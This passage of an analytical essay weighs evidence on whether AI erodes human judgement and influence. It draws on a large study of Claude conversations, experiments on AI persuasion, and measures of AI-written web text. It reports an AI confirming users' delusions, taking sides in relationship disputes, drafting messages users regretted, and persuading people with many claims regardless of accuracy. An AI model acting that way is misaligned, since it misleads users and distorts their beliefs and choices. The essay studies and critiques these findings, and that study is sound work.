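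A harder problem is that AI could change what people want. If an AI-run government decided on a policy and then persuaded the public to support it, policy would match public opinion almost perfectly even though citizens had no influence. Surveying people about proposals before the government takes a position would help, but not if the persuasion had started years earlier.

Enns recommends audit studies, among other methods, for measuring unequal responsiveness. Researchers could send officials matching requests for help from invented citizens, some of whom mention paying taxes on their wages and others living on state payments. The comparison doesn't depend on what the real public wants, so persuasion can't distort it in the same way. If officials already helped the taxpayers more, and the difference grew as AI profits replaced wage taxes, that would support the claim. Equal help for both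 groups throughout would be only modest evidence against it, because officials can help individuals even when their government ignores what the public wants.

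## Records of AI use and measures of cultural influence

If AI can change what people want, records of their conversations with it may show the effects. The largest study of such records found that AI seldom undermined a user's judgement severely within a single conversation. Experiments have found that AI is more persuasive than expert debaters, although most of the change in opinion fades within months. It is harder to tell who controls a culture, because the usual measure, the share of text that AI writes, doesn't account for how people come to read that text.

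### A million and a half conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* analyses 1,499,397 conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors were at Anthropic when it came out. The other two, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

The researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. If someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest, an AI model could disempower them by convincing them that the forest is scrubland, pressuring them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or drafting a public comment that misstates their position. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who relies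 on GPS and can't navigate by the stars is no less empowered in this sense.

A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. A small AI model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as most coding help, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these from "none" to "severe". A severe rating for distorted beliefs meant, for example, that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the whole sample:

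| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

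In some of the worst conversations, Claude agreed that intelligence agencies were persecuting the user, or called a user's partner "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side. It also wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word. Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely pushed back.

In about 720 conversations (0.048%), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and often seemed to have acted on it. In about 270 (0.018%), they seemed to have acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". The true numbers are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

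### The trend and the users' ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain the whole increase.

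A change in who leaves ratings might explain the rise. Suppose 40 of 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 500 others are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model reduces those complaints to 100, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 4% to 6.7%, although there are still 40 such conversations. The researchers mention this possibility and don't claim to know the cause.

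Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed above it when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People evidently notice a message that doesn't sound like them more easily than a mistaken belief, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether AI leaves their judgement intact.

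Companies use human feedback to train AI, so these ratings could also encourage disempowering answers. The researchers tested this with 360 invented prompts designed to tempt Claude into such answers. Claude wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and a scoring model of the kind used in training picked the best. Its choices neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much, which is mild evidence against a strong commercial push towards dependence.

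### What the records leave out

All the conversations came from one company's product, and other AI models have different personalities and attract different users. The researchers published their rating instructions, so other companies could repeat the study.

The ratings are uncertain. One person labelled 50 conversations, and Claude's ratings matched that person's 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. On a four-level scale, someone who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

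Small errors matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. The study found roughly 1,140 conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs. If Claude had wrongly given that rating to 0.7% of the 110,233 conversations it examined, about 770 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A check of 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. The count could also be too low, because the first filter missed about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential in testing.

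The study also didn't compare Claude with human advisers. A friend who hears about a bad break-up may also call the absent partner a narcissist and be just as wrong. Without knowing how often friends, websites and fortune-tellers mislead people, we can't tell whether talking to Claude makes people's judgement better or worse overall. Because the study set out to count harm, it didn't count the people whom Claude talked out of a delusion or helped to work out what they wanted.

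Finally, the researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow the users afterwards, so they could not distinguish a thousand people who each had one bad conversation from a hundred who each had ten. The hundred would matter more because the hypothesis is about lasting dependence.

### From individual users to society

Situational disempowerment is different from a loss of influence. By the study's definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values is empowered, while a president who believes an AI-confirmed conspiracy theory is not. The researchers connect the two ideas through competition, because they expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, but their work systematically departs from human values, more and more of the economy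 and culture will depart from those values too.

This argument has several weak points. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, where market competition hardly applies, and very low in software, where it is intense. The study also did not find that users with distorted judgement do better at work. We might expect them to do worse, since a manager who believes in imaginary plots will probably make bad decisions. The distortions would also have to push society in a common direction. If Claude tells both spouses in a divorce that they are right, it may harm them both without shifting society in any direction.

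The researchers also concede that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A company's staff could have good judgement and still have no say because nobody asks them. Low rates of situational disempowerment are therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis, and higher rates would be only weak evidence for it.

### AI against expert persuaders

The evidence is stronger on what AI can do when someone tells it to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told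 which kind of partner they had.

AI moved opinion further than every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| The best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 4.1 |

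AI's advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with the coached debaters. Persuasion correlated more closely with the number of factual claims than with the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

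In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects did not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also no longer detected any effect on donations.

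These experiments measure AI's ability to persuade people rather than its effect on a culture. The participants were paid to read and reply, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, both campaigns could use AI, and most voters would ignore long messages from either. The researchers also chose what AI argued for. When an AI model persuades people on its owner's behalf, the owner gains influence, which fits the idea that power is concentrating in a few people better than the idea that humans are losing power to AI.

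The most important unknown is whether the effects of many conversations add up. If each conversation left a lasting change of 1.9 points and these accumulated, ten would move someone by 19 points, but if each only renewed the effect of the last, the lasting change would stay at around 2 points. Either could be true of someone who talks to the same AI model every day for years.

### How much text AI writes

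Kulveit and colleagues proposed comparing how much popular content people and AI create. Visokay, Pan and colleagues provide the best recent estimate for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and 2026, and used pages from before 2022, when AI-written text was rare, to help correct for false alarms. By August 2026, about 24% of the pages that web crawlers can reach contained text written or edited by AI. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

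AI text is less common on the best-connected websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them, giving more weight to links from well-connected sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% in the bottom group. The two lowest groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, account for almost four-fifths of the growth.

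Links are only a rough guide to readership. A separate audit that Visokay and colleagues cite found signs of AI use in roughly 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025, mostly in small local papers. Together, these figures suggest that AI was used in perhaps a tenth of widely read published text. This estimate leaves out the answers people read inside chatbots, which AI writes in full, and includes articles that a journalist wrote and AI only polished.

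A page can exist without anyone reading it. If AI writes 24 of every 100 pages and each gets 10 visits, while the other 76 get 1,000 visits each, AI accounts for 24% of the pages but only 0.3% of the reading. If AI's share of pages doubled but its share of reading stayed below 1%, the culture would hardly have changed.

### Who chooses what spreads

Even AI's share of reading would not show who is in control. A newspaper editor who commissions ten AI drafts and prints the best one is still choosing what readers see. On a social media site, people could write every post while an algorithm decided which ones anybody saw. *Memetic Capture* therefore separates the production of culture from its selection, and both from participation, meaning whether people develop their ideas with each other or with AI. It proposes an index that combines these with a measure of diversity:

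index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity.

Each jurisdiction would choose its own weights (the w's), which add up to 1. The index improves on counting pages because its production measure gives more weight to works that get more attention. But greater diversity could hide a fall in human selection, and it is unclear how to score a feed whose ranking rules people wrote. The index would trigger a regulatory review if any component fell too far within a year, but *Memetic Capture* doesn't specify a threshold.

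*Memetic Capture* treats recommendation algorithms as proof that AI has already changed culture and politics, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014 and can't document later elections. The paper also weakens its own example by citing the same work elsewhere when it lists recommendation algorithms among the technologies that shaped human participation in culture without replacing it.

To support the claim, researchers would need experiments that give some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one, and compare their opinions. If the ranked feed did change opinions, they would still have to establish who was responsible. If executives set an algorithm to maximise the time people spend on a site, and it does, a few people have gained a lot of influence over everyone else. The evidence for disempowerment by AI would be better if the executives tried to change what spread and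 couldn't.

According to *Memetic Capture*, cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing", because people whose values have shifted will judge the new culture by their new values. The conversation study partly supports this, since users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs remained satisfied. But users who had sent messages that didn't sound like them often noticed. Researchers can also look for shifts that people don't notice in themselves by comparing people who use AI heavily with similar people who don't.

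### Testing long-term users

The conversation study could not observe reliance that builds up slowly. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes this process with a mathematical model. If r is the share of a person's behaviour that follows an AI adviser, then

next r = (1 − d) × r + g × (1 − r),

where g is how much each exchange increases reliance and d is how quickly reliance fades. With invented values of 0.05 for g and 0.02 for d, someone who starts at 10% reaches 14% after one exchange, 42% after ten and 57% after twenty. No single exchange would look alarming. If the adviser then stopped building reliance, it would take about 34 further rounds to halve.

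The model contains no data, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own. But it suggests that short tests can mislead. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI adviser that maximises users' approval builds up their reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15.

A good study would therefore follow people for years. Researchers could randomly divide 3,000 volunteers into three groups. The first would get an AI adviser that remembers them, the second regular access to a human adviser, and the third a payment for not using AI for personal advice. Every six months, everyone would compete for prize money by making 40 small decisions, such as choosing a phone contract or judging a neighbours' dispute, each with an AI recommendation. Ten of the recommendations would be bad in ways a careful person could spot. As with override rates in organisations, the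 share of advice people reject means little unless researchers know how much of it was wrong.

The volunteers would then make similar decisions without any advice. They would also write down at the start what they valued most, and do so again each year. These results after three years would count against the hypothesis:

- The AI group rejects as much bad advice as it did at the start, and as much as the other groups do.
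- It makes equally good decisions without help.
- Its values have changed no more than those of the group with human advisers.

If this outcome had a 50% chance under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis and a 75% chance under the benign account, observing it would lower the probability of the hypothesis from 20% to about 14%. The drop is modest because people with sound judgement can still lose influence over institutions. The opposite result would matter more for the delegation ratchet, since people who can no longer decide well without AI would struggle to take decisions back from it.

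A similar test could show whether human taste still decides what spreads. Researchers would pair AI-written and human-written articles that readers had rated equally harmful or dull, and track their audiences for a year. If the AI articles lost readers as fast as the human ones, that would count against the idea that AI lets bad ideas spread without people's support. A proponent of that idea could object that AI had already changed the readers' tastes. To check this, the volunteers who had avoided AI advice could rate the same articles, although they would still have grown up with algorithm-ranked feeds.
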